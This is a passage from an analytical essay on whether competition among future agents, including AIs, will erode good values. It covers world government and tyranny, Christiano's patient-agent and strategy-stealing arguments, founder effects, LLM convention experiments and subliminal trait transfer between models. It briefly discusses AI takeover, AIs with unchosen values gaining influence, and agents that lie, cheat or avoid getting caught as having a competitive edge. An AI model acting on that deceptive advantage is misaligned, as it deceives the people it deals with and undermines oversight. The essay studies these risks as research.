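The vertical bar means "given that". Someone who puts each factor at 0.7 gets a bound of 0.7³, or about 34%. With 0.5 for each, the bound is 12.5%. To bring it below 1% with three equal factors, each must be under about 0.215, so one must be at least 78% confident in each condition even after the earlier ones have failed. Near-certainty about a single condition would also be enough. Assadi doesn't estimate the factors. The formula is meant to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility.

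These figures also apply only if humanity neither goes extinct nor loses power to uncontrolled AI first. For someone who gives those disasters a combined 20% chance, the 34% falls to about 27% (34% × 0.8).

The assumption that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail may be wrong. Competition might push the world somewhere people would have chosen anyway, for instance if customers keep rewarding honest agents, as Boudry and Friederich expect. Differences in growth might also be too small or too brief to matter. Someone who gives the assumption only an even chance of being true can conclude only that the probability is at least half the figure, or about 17%.

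In the interview, Assadi emphasizes whether choice is possible at all more than whether people would have liked the result. The assumption is much more plausible on that reading, since it is hard to see how anyone could steer a world with no government, no agreements and no secure refuge. But the 34% is then the chance that nobody is steering, and some unsteered futures could be perfectly good.

The formula also treats each condition as either present or absent. *The choice transition*, an essay on whether people can choose the world's long-run path, describes the current barriers to doing so as matters of degree. States that can't agree on the whole future might still agree to ban one especially harmful kind of agent, but the formula, which multiplies three yes-or-no probabilities, can't represent such partial agreements.

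### The risk of permanent tyranny

World government is the most direct of the three remedies, and Caplan gives a strong argument against it in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He argues that poor performance didn't bring down the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. It softened after they died and their successors were no longer willing to do what was needed to maintain it. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng let Chinese farming return to private hands in practice, and Gorbachev's modest reforms got out of control.

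Caplan thinks leaders like these lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from others and falls behind rivals that may one day remove it. The leaders of a totalitarian state that covered the whole world would have no better society to compare it with, and the state could stagnate for centuries with no rival to remove it. Hanson fears stagnation even under a world government that isn't cruel.

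Bostrom's singleton could tax fast growers indefinitely because it would have no outside competitors, and Caplan's tyranny would stay in power for the same reason. Some technologies, such as those that prevent aging, could also help either to control selection or to preserve a tyranny. Assadi suggests that people who never age could keep their values and so choose the future. Caplan observes that if Stalin and Mao had been able to stay in peak condition, they would probably still be ruling.

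Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He raises this to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall at all. These figures imply he gives a single world state no more than a 20% chance, since 25% of 20% is already 5%. He acknowledges that the figures are guesses, and they rest on little historical evidence. He counts the Soviet bloc's collapse as roughly one case because it was so interconnected, and the Nazis fell only because they lost a war.

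*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview for people choosing careers, rates the danger somewhat below the most pressing ones because it requires several unlikely steps. A regime would have to gain control over much of the world and then entrench itself. But creating a world government would complete most of the first step, so this reasoning is less reassuring when applied to proposals for one.

In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from tyranny better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government will probably begin democratically, and that the danger is what it turns into. Bostrom also said that one country might use an AI breakthrough to subdue the rest, but Caplan thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for that. That reply is less convincing if a leading country's growth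 can keep it ahead after its inventions leak, as Davidson's scenarios suggest it might.

Bostrom acknowledges the risk, writing that with a bad singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". He answers that a singleton need not resemble a large bureaucracy. It could enforce a few background rules so quietly that people hardly noticed it, and leave everything else to many different independent groups. It could also preserve different societies so that people in one could see the failures of another. He leaves open whether anyone should promote a singleton now.

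A minimal singleton would be much more pleasant to live under, but it would still have to be powerful. To stop selection, it must be able to find fast-growing agents anywhere and tax or forbid them, and by definition it can defeat any challenge to its rule. It would stay minimal only as long as its constitution, or whoever controlled it, kept it that way.

Assadi suggests that multilateral coordination may be a more promising aim than world government. Caplan's odds support this if the countries involved remain independent, but he worries that they wouldn't. An environmental treaty might need an agency with real powers, which would end up running much of each member's economy, and the members might gradually merge, as he thinks European countries have half done. Keeping the right to leave would give countries some protection against merging, but any of them could then leave, drop the restraints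 and grow faster than the rest.

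## Patient agents: can unselfish values survive competition?

Bostrom's tax and the treaties Assadi describes would both hold back the fastest growers, but two AI researchers, Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, have argued that good values might survive without such limits. Assadi traces the argument to Shulman in 2012, and Christiano developed it in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). They think that competition mainly rewards patience and that a patient agent can have almost any values. They therefore dispute the premise that competition rewards traits we don't value.

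### Growing first and spending later

Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first starts making people happy straight away, the second will outgrow it. Christiano points out that the first agent can foresee this, so it will gather and defend resources as its rival does, or join others to stop the rival, and make people happy later. Until then the two agents behave alike, so selection can't favour one goal over the other.

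Some numbers show what patience is worth. Take three lineages of equal size, each earning a continuously compounded return of 5% a year. The first reinvests everything, because growth is all it wants. The second spends a fifth of its return on good lives as it goes, so it grows at 4%. After 500 years, its size relative to the first is

exp((0.04 − 0.05) × 500) = exp(−5) ≈ 1/148.

Even with everything it has spent added back, the total is less than 1% of what the first lineage owns.

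The third lineage also wants good lives, but it spends nothing until the race is over, so it keeps pace. In practice it would have to check that its copies still shared its goal. If the checks cost 0.1 percentage points of growth, it ends with

exp(−0.001 × 500) = exp(−0.5) ≈ 61%

of the leader's wealth, and it can then spend that wealth on good lives. Five centuries at 5% is about 36 doublings, so in Hanson's emulation economy, which doubles every month, the second lineage would fall just as far behind in three years.

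Shulman applied the idea to Hanson's race across space, in which colonies that use resources for anything except expansion fall behind. He imagined "Eudaimonians", who want rich and happy lives, racing against "Locusts", who want only to spread. Both send out probes that copy themselves. A probe must carry an enormous amount of information anyway, so instructions to build a happy civilisation at the end might add a billionth to the data and slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter less than meteorite strikes and other accidents.

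These figures are guesses, with a limited margin for error. If the two civilisations start ten light years apart and the penalty is more than a thousand times larger than Shulman supposes, the Locusts can overtake the Eudaimonians even on the Eudaimonians' own side. Shulman also relies on the race being finite. Even a penalty of a trillionth would eventually decide an endless race, but the universe is expanding, so probes can only ever reach galaxies within a few billion light years.

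### Why history looks different

Christiano gives two explanations for why evolution has produced so much selfishness, even if selection is indifferent to goals. Animals follow short-sighted drives rather than working back from a distant goal, and the drives that spread are those that happen to produce survival and offspring. Organisations have a similar weakness. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want to expand for some further purpose find it hard to do so without compromising that purpose.

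People and institutions also pass on their values imperfectly. Children don't simply adopt their parents' values. A foundation can grow only by hiring, and its new staff gradually pull it back toward the values of the people available to hire.

Machines that plan well and copy their values exactly would remove both obstacles. Christiano expects selection among them to favour those that care most about the distant future, just as patient investors end up richer than impatient ones. He thinks selfish desires would lose influence, because most of them concern the near future.

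Humanity's long-term wishes would remain. Christiano guesses that a future built on a bargain among them would be perhaps ten times worse than one built on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also suspects that altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create huge numbers of happy new people. That follows only if a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, as he believes.

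### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano returned to the subject in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player has no winning strategy in games where an extra move can never hurt. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it. Applied to AI, the assumption is that agents with good values can use any strategy for gaining influence that an agent with bad values and similar resources can use. If this held exactly, people who began with 99% of the world's resources would end with about 99% of the influence over its future.

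In the comments on the post, Christiano accepts several ways this could fail. People may not understand or care about the long term, and may hand their resources to an AI with other aims because it seems like a good idea at the time. Even if researchers learn to give AIs the right goals, some developers may not try, and whatever values their AIs end up with will gain influence. AIs that care more about the distant future than people do would also gain a one-time advantage. Christiano doesn't think this changes the basic dynamics. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, replied that a one-time advantage could still make us lose much of the universe's potential value.

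Dai also saw a conflict between obedience and competitiveness. An AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will also act on the user's mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage against an AI with no user. Christiano answered that the relevant wishes are less like "start a car company" and more like "make me money, and keep me in control of it". An AI could follow such an instruction very competently without knowing what its user ultimately wants. But the user still has to recognise whether they are in control, which gets harder as the AI's plans become more complicated.

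### Copying values faithfully

A patient lineage gains nothing from waiting if its later copies no longer share its values. Assadi gives reasons to think advanced AIs could keep their values stable. They need not die and leave their work to successors who disagree with them, error correction could preserve very detailed values, and an AI whose goals had drifted could be reset to an earlier state.

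Someone must first build an AI with stable values worth preserving. In the comments on the 2013 essay, Dai doubted that this would happen in time, or that such an AI could compete with other designs. Dai noted that many researchers preferred to build a "heuristic soup", a mixture of useful habits with no clear goal. Christiano put the chance that people would manage the transition well at between 50% and 90%, partly because everyone wants the same outcome.

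Dai's phrase describes today's models fairly well. Developers shape their behaviour through training, but can't directly write a goal into them or reliably tell what goals they have. Each retraining may also change a model's values, so even though software can be copied exactly, AI lineages don't yet inherit values as faithfully as the argument requires.

If drift passes 0.1% of a lineage's resources each year to members who have changed their minds, the loyal members end with the same 61% as if they had spent those resources on checks to prevent it. Carlsmith observes in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete?* (2025) that an agent that doesn't care what its successors want can ignore both problems.

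Values can also drift without competition. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, notes that selection on human values is weak today, apart from cases like the Shakers, a religious group that forbade having children. Our values keep changing anyway. Tomasik expects future agents' values to be very different from ours, even if some form of altruism survives.

### An end to the race

The patient lineage must also be able to stop reinvesting everything at some point, or its patience only delays its defeat. Suppose that after 500 years it is the same size as the lineage that cares only about growth, and it starts spending a fifth of its return. If its rival keeps reinvesting everything and can still turn growth into territory, the patient lineage will be 1/148 of its rival's size after another 500 years.

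So either there must be nothing left to claim, or the lineage must be able to hold what it has. A strong defensive advantage would help with the second. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that conflict in space favours defence at about 80%. Attackers would have to move their forces across vast distances, so whoever reached a star first could protect it with a small part of its resources. On that estimate, letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value.

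The commenter mentioned some serious exceptions. The most efficient structures in space may be soft targets, and agents with few resources might be able to trigger "vacuum decay", a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Carlsmith said in the talk that he often hears people predict that defence will win in space, and he sounded surprised by their confidence. Nobody has experienced such a conflict, so the 80% is a guess about physics and weapons that don't exist.

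### Agents that never spend

Waiting could itself favour agents that never spend. In theory, selection is neutral between them and agents that plan to spend after the race, since both grow equally fast until it ends. But agents that plan to spend have to judge when it is safe to start. Those that start too early fall behind those that wait longer, and behind agents that want only to grow and so can't make this mistake.

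Carlsmith sees a general pressure in this direction, because agents that come to want power for its own sake may compete better than those that want it for something else. He considers this a harder problem than ordinary wasteful competition. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so both could gain from an agreement. Locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to consume resources as fast as possible.

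Locusts might also gain from waste. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy makes a probe 1% faster on its way to the next. A Locust wouldn't hesitate to do this, unlike someone who wanted to live in the galaxy. Shulman answers that Eudaimonians would burn resources too, early on, when extra speed wins a great deal of territory. They would stop as unclaimed space ran out and speed became less valuable, and they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached. How much they lost by stopping would depend on how much speed they could gain from burning more, which is again a question about physics.

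Other handicaps would matter well before anyone leaves the solar system. Carlsmith's examples include refusing to lie or cheat, having fragile human bodies to protect, and taking time to reflect while a rival acts. Hendrycks's agent that is told not to get caught can lie and cheat, which gives it an advantage over a law-abiding one. An audience member objected that bad agents may have scruples and weaknesses too. Carlsmith agreed that the test is a little unfair, because he can choose any imaginable rival, and the real competition may never produce the one with the advantage. He added that competitiveness isn't a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

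Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Millidge argues that human values aren't arbitrary, because Malthusian competition produced them. If so, similar values might appear again among AIs without any patient lineage to preserve them. A comment on *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* gives a good reason for doubt. A clever enough AI can recognise when cooperation, exploration or play is useful without caring about friendship or curiosity. Evolution gave humans those feelings partly because our ancestors couldn't work this out.

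### Patience without kindness

Even if selection rewards patience, patient agents may not be unselfish. Tomasik accepts that strategic altruists could compete, but expects them to remain a minority because companies and states are strategic too. He doubts that thinking a million years ahead gives anyone much advantage over rich and powerful people who plan for a few decades. The rich can invest in AI companies and influence what AIs value, just as altruists can. Some egoists may also become patient, since a person who expects to live for a billion years has selfish reasons to care about the distant future.

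Tomasik therefore starts by assuming that the future balance between selfish and unselfish forces will resemble the balance among powerful people today. He distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change because it is often easy to construct an equally convincing argument for the opposite. His starting point is reasonable, but it gives little weight to the one change Christiano's argument depends on, the ability to copy values exactly, which nobody has had before.

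Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, adds another kind of patient competitor: fanatics. Crawford uses the replicator equation, a standard model of how groups' shares of a population change:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is a group's share, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate for the population. A group gains share whenever it spreads faster than average.

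In the hopeful version, 1% of people care about the long term and have values like Christiano's. They spread at a rate of 1.5, compared with 1 for everyone else, and make up about 60% of the population after ten steps. Crawford then adds fanatics, who start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The fanatics overtake the altruists after just over five steps. The altruists peak at about 20% after eight steps and then decline, though they still spread faster than ordinary people.

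Crawford invented these rates and admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead for long. But altruists are just as unlikely to always spread faster than every fanatical group, and fear and crisis have helped fanatical groups grow quickly in the past. Crawford also argues that people who care about the long term have more reason to hesitate before drastic action, because they worry about causing lasting harm. Leaders who think only about the next few years may therefore shape the distant future more, without meaning to.

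### Why starting shares matter

If patient agents all grow at the same rate, each keeps the share it started with. No rival grows fast enough to erase an early lead, so the lead lasts as long as the competition does. The outcome is therefore path dependent, and resignation makes little sense, because what people do before the competition begins may affect everything after it.

This gives people a reason to work on what AIs value and on who controls them. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It recommends that people who care equally about all periods of time try to improve the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become locked in this century, as well as reduce extinction risk. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) puts more weight on institutions and argues that choosing the right ones may matter more than imagining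 the best possible future. Christiano mostly wanted to prevent disruptions, though he thought it worth some effort to make altruism more common sooner.

The argument also weakens the case for a single world authority, because good values could survive without one. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least to keep Locusts from arising or growing strong. The urgency of that restraint depends on how large their advantage is and how long the competition lasts. Suppose Locusts start with 1% of all resources and grow 0.1 percentage points faster than everyone else. They would hold about 1.6% after 500 years, which hardly justifies a world authority, but 60% after 5,000 years.

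But 5,000 years of growth at 5% would multiply resources by about 10¹⁰⁸, far more than the number of atoms in our galaxy. The race for unclaimed resources would have to end long before the Locusts' small advantage gave them a majority. Once it ended, the Locusts could gain only by taking what others held, and patient agents would need defences good enough to stop them.

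## Founder effects: when starting conditions decide the outcome

Patient agents keep the shares they start with only if they all grow at the same rate. When some grow faster than others, an early lead can disappear or become permanent, depending on what makes an agent successful.

In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their descendants inherit whatever genes the founders happened to carry. A rare form of dwarfism is unusually common among the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, and geneticists have traced it to one couple who settled there in the 1740s. The gene became common because there were so few founders, not because it helped anyone survive. More broadly, a founder effect is any lasting influence that a population's first members have on it.

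### When selection erases the start

If type B leaves 5% more copies than type A in every generation, however common either type is, B wins from almost any starting mix. A large head start for A only delays the result.

Luck matters while B is very rare. If the number of copies each agent leaves varies at random, a single B with a 5% advantage will die out about nine times in ten. Once there are a hundred Bs, they are almost certain to win.

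Selection can quickly erase a difference. *Laboratory Selection Quickly Erases Historical Differentiation* describes fruit fly populations that differed strongly in early fertility because their founders came from different places. After 14 generations in the same laboratory conditions, the populations had converged.

### When the start decides

The result changes if an agent's success depends on how many others are like it. Suppose agents meet at random and need a shared convention, such as a format for contracts. Two agents that both use convention A earn 2 each, two that both use B earn 3 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. If a share p of the population uses A, average earnings are

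A: 2p  B: 3(1 − p).

A does better when 2p > 3(1 − p), which means p > 0.6. If 70% start with A, its users earn 1.4 on average and B's users earn 0.9, so A spreads until everyone uses it. If 50% start with A, its users earn 1.0 and B's earn 1.5, so B takes over. The replicator equation, which Crawford used for fanatics and altruists, becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(5p − 3).

Agents using A earn more than those using the alternative when A's share is above 60%, and less when it is below. Once everyone uses A, each agent earns 2. They would each earn 3 if they all used the alternative, but an agent that switches alone earns nothing. More than 40% would have to switch together for the alternative to earn more than A.

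Raising the payoff for matching on B does little to help B spread when nearly all agents start on A. If a match on A had a payoff of 2 and a match on B had a payoff of b, A would survive from any starting share above b/(2 + b). With 99% of agents on A, B's payoff would have to exceed 198, or 99 times A's, before B could spread.

In practice, agents rarely meet entirely at random. If B's users met one another more than two-thirds of the time, they would earn more than 2 each and could spread from a small cluster. Separate groups would also help B, because a group that used B would earn 50% more than one that used A and might outgrow it. A bad convention is therefore most likely to last when everyone shares it, which might happen if cheap communication pushed digital minds toward a single culture, as Hanson thinks it would.

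### When early luck fixes the shares

The Pólya urn shows how luck can have lasting effects when neither type is better. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The first draw moves red's share from a half to either a third or two-thirds, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

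A larger founding population makes the outcome depend less on luck. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, red's final share will be between about 43% and 57% in 95% of cases. Even a small advantage changes the result. If each red draw added two red balls and each blue draw added one blue ball, red's share would approach 100% whatever the starting mix.

The economist Brian Arthur applied similar reasoning to markets in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. If one gets far enough ahead by chance, every later buyer chooses it, even those who would naturally prefer the other. If a lead of ten buyers is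 enough, the lead rises and falls like the score in a coin-tossing game until one technology is ten ahead, which takes 100 buyers on average. The winner need not be the technology that would have served people better in the long run.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski started 12 identical populations of E. coli in 1988, and they have now passed 80,000 generations, according to IFLScience. The bacteria feed on glucose in a liquid that also contains a lot of citrate, which E. coli normally can't use when oxygen is present. Lenski at first thought all 12 populations were following the same path, as Minnich and Hovde (2025) recall in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. But after about 31,500 generations, bacteria in one population began to use citrate, and their numbers later grew several-fold.

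Lenski's team freezes samples of its bacteria every 500 generations, so Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, could replay evolution from different points. None of 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain evolved the ability to use citrate, and neither did any of 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Later strains did so significantly more often, though still very rarely. Blount concluded that one or more earlier mutations had made the change possible.

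Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that intense competition had helped keep the population from using citrate, a rich source of food, for thousands of generations. They inserted the first mutation needed for citrate use into strains from different times in the experiment. It probably gave the original strain an advantage of about 1%, but other mutations then improved growth on glucose by much more, so citrate users would have lost to bacteria with those mutations. The mutation was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of them it reduced fitness by more than 20%. Citrate use could succeed only after further mutations had restored its benefit and adaptation to glucose had slowed.

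The 12 populations had identical founders, so this is strictly speaking path dependence without a founder effect. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* distinguishes chance (which mutations happen to arise and succeed) from history (differences in genetic starting points). Here chance acted first, and the resulting mutations limited what could happen next.

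What the environment selects for also affects how strongly a population's past limits its future. No other population in the experiment evolved the ability to use citrate in the next 20 years, but Minnich and Hovde's laboratory produced citrate users quickly by selecting for them directly. Long coexistence can also end in extinction. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) reports that bacteria that couldn't use citrate survived alongside those that could for more than 10,000 generations, then died out.

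### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models form conventions without being told to. The researchers repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and asked each to pick one of ten letters. Agents gained 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch, and could see only their last five rounds. Their instructions didn't mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the 15th round.

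Which letter won depended partly on luck, but some letters won more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference on their first move. With only two letters to choose from, a preference appeared by an agent's third interaction. The models reacted differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on the letter involved.

The researchers then added committed agents that always used the rival letter. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. For the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter was established. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

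The social scientists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues responded that every model they questioned described the game as being against a single opponent. The models' answers also gave repeating a move after a match as the best strategy. If agents had always followed that rule, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed.

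Later work suggests that early luck matters less in larger groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that above a certain size, groups that reach agreement always agree on the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and word pair, and about 10,000 for another. According to *Indirect tipping* (2026), the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also varies with group size, but levels off in large enough groups.

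If millions of agents ran on one model, luck in their first few meetings would therefore hardly matter. The model's developer would in effect have chosen the convention, probably without knowing it. Real populations will mix agents from several developers, and these experiments did not test such mixtures.

### Cooperation across generations of agents

Cooperation may be more sensitive to starting conditions. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an experiment in which 12 agents took turns giving some of their resources to one another, and each recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, GPT-4o agents became less so, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents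 made little lasting progress.

Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude groups, whose first-generation donations averaged 50%, 53% and 54%. It failed in the other two, which started at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold like the one in the two-convention example. But if starting donations had no influence, the three successful groups would still have had the three highest starting donations one time in ten. Vallinder and Hughes also couldn't rule out that new Claude agents tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they had read.

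In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of a profitable agent's instructions. In ten groups, agents paid a fine for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In ten others, they paid for each token, or piece of text, they produced, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. To check whether accuracy would change without this selection, the researchers also ran control groups in which they replaced agents at random. Accuracy there rose from 38% to 67%, but the groups varied too much to rule out chance.

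In eight of the ten groups that paid for text, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. But all ten groups that paid for text finished less accurate than any of the ten groups that paid fines. The payment rule therefore determined what the descendants were like, even when they all shared one founder.

### What models inherit from one another

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, reported a less obvious kind of inheritance. In the basic set-up, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also describes, a researcher tells a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and has it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes starts to prefer cats too, though the lists contain no mention of cats.

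A student model trained on a teacher's outputs picks up the teacher's preferences best when the two are copies of the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. When both came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any comparison student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random settings and seen their data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

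Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters by training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions. It reached almost 60% accuracy, compared with about 27% for a student whose teacher lacked the skill. A student built on a different base model gained almost nothing.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can transfer between models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to a low-compute training method that adjusts only a small add-on to the model, but Tang and colleagues also saw transfer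 when they retrained the whole model.

A developer who keeps building on one base model may therefore pass on traits that nobody chose or noticed, and could remove most of them by starting again from a new base model. None of the preferences in these experiments put the student at a disadvantage. A fondness for cats can persist because selection doesn't act on it, just as it doesn't act on the colour of a ball in Pólya's urn. A trait that drove customers away would be much less likely to last.

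### MacAskill's case that early choices will last

Hanson compares influencing the far future to disturbing a river, and thinks people are rarely near a tipping point where a small effort would make a big difference. On this view, competition eventually erases most of the effects of what anyone does now. The philosopher William MacAskill disagrees in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He accepts that societies have always been in flux, but argues that this doesn't mean they always will be, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot.

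MacAskill thinks the main causes of flux may soon end. Like Assadi, he points out that AIs need not die and hand over to successors who disagree with them, and that a dominant power or strong defences could keep rivals from interfering. He adds that designers will be able to choose what new minds want, and that there may eventually be little left to invent, so new technology would stop destabilising established powers.

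One of MacAskill's examples is a constitution that AI enforces. A dominant government trains an AI to uphold the constitution, gives it control of the police and the army, and stores copies of it in many places. As the working AIs learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that their goals are still the same. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

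Such a government might secure its future in stages, first making itself safe for ten years, then using that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods would take it past a million years. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each one, it would have a 42% chance of surviving them all. By contrast, a government with a 99% chance of surviving each decade, and no way to improve on that, would have practically no chance of lasting a million years.

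MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. He also argues that people who want to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the distant future already accept part of his view. A takeover would probably leave a growing civilisation of AIs, so they must believe that this civilisation would stay worse than a human one.

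A reader of *Is there anything we can do*, MacAskill's summary of the argument on the forum LessWrong, objected that the power to redesign minds leads to instability. The worry is reasonable because this power also creates new variants for selection to act on. The power would preserve old values only if those in charge used it for that purpose and could stop everyone else from using it differently.

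MacAskill and Hanson disagree more about how long competition will last than about what it does. World domination, binding treaties and strong defence all protect early choices by ending or weakening competition. If competition continues, a country whose constitution slows its growth will fall behind its neighbours no matter how faithfully its AIs enforce the law, just as the country that imposes Bostrom's tax does.

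History offers some evidence that founding choices can persist. Assadi mentions constitutions and religions as contingent choices that have lasted without any obvious competitive advantage, and quotes John Adams's 1787 prediction that American institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". MacAskill suggests that some of the American founders' values could last for an extremely long time if the United States builds superintelligence first and liberal ideas shape what follows. But at today's pace, the economy doubles only about 17 times in 250 years, roughly the time since the American founding, and an economy that doubled every month would do the same in a year and a half.

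### Early character, rules and resources

Developers can change a model's character fairly easily, but whoever trains its successor can change it again. Honesty, for example, would last longer if it worked like a convention. If most agents refused to deal with liars, being honest would be an advantage because honesty was common, and a few liars could not easily spread. This would require agents to be able to tell which others were honest. Such a convention would preserve honesty much more reliably than training it into an early model and hoping that later ones inherit it.

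The first rules for agents are more likely to last than later ones. They include how an agent proves whom it works for and who pays when it causes harm. Companies will build products around these rules, which makes switching expensive, as in Arthur's markets. Rules can shape an agent's character, as Pilgrim and colleagues found, but not always as intended. Charging for text also made agents far less accurate. A hasty standard could do similar damage and be just as hard to replace as a good one.

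The first division of resources could last longest of all, but only if owners can defend what they have. In MacAskill's example, whoever reaches other star systems first, or pays most for them at an auction, could keep them indefinitely if they are easy to defend. He estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy, so the division might come soon after AI speeds up industry. It would be much easier to agree on a fair division before anyone has a claim to protect. If attack is easier than defence, even a fair division will last only until someone is strong enough to overturn it.

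## Social Darwinism and historicism: earlier claims that selection was inevitable

Hanson compares trying to influence the far future to splashing in a river. In 1894 the American sociologist William Graham Sumner used much the same image against social reformers. Historians usually group Sumner with the English philosopher Herbert Spencer as the leading "social Darwinists". Both wrote that large forces would carry society along regardless of what reformers did, and enough time has passed to compare their claims with what happened.

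### Spencer's necessary progress

In *Social Statics* (1851), Spencer defined evil as a mismatch between a creature and its conditions. He thought a shrub withers in poor soil for the same kind of reason that people rob and cheat one another, which is that they still have some traits suited to their ancestors' predatory life. Spencer believed such mismatches always shrink, because abilities people don't need fade and those their circumstances demand grow stronger, as a blacksmith's arm does. He concluded that progress is "not an accident, but a necessity" and that humanity must end up perfectly suited to living in society.

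Spencer thought past improvement made this only a "plausible speculation", but he believed he had made it certain by finding the law behind it. That law required parents to pass on abilities they had acquired during their lives. As Leonard (2009) recounts in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism*, the biologist August Weismann cut off the tails of mice in the 1880s and found that their offspring still had normal tails, which many people took as a refutation of the inheritance of acquired traits. Spencer remained a leading defender of the idea. He later conceded that perfect adaptation would take infinite time, because the pressure to adapt weakens as the mismatch shrinks.

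He also came to write as if people could prevent progress, which implies that it wasn't a necessity. In an 1891 essay quoted on the website This Is Common Sense, he opposed socialism because he believed "it would stop the progress" to a better society.

### Sumner's river

In *The Absurd Effort to Make the World Over* (1894), Sumner criticised reformers such as the novelist Edward Bellamy, who wanted the public to run industry. He argued that industry becomes more productive by organising people under stricter discipline, and that this organisation shapes everything else, including politics, morals and marriage. Workers complain about the discipline, he said, but nobody wants to give up the comfort it brings. He wrote that we can't control what is inevitable, so we have to "adjust ourselves to it", and that the great stream of time would "sweep on just the same in spite of us". He accepted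 that reformers might alter the course of events slightly over a long time, but thought other forces would have changed the whole problem by then.

This is an early statement of the adaptive response, but Sumner showed at most that industrial wealth requires strict discipline. That discipline is inevitable only if no one will accept a little less wealth in return for shorter hours or safer work, which is a claim about what people want.

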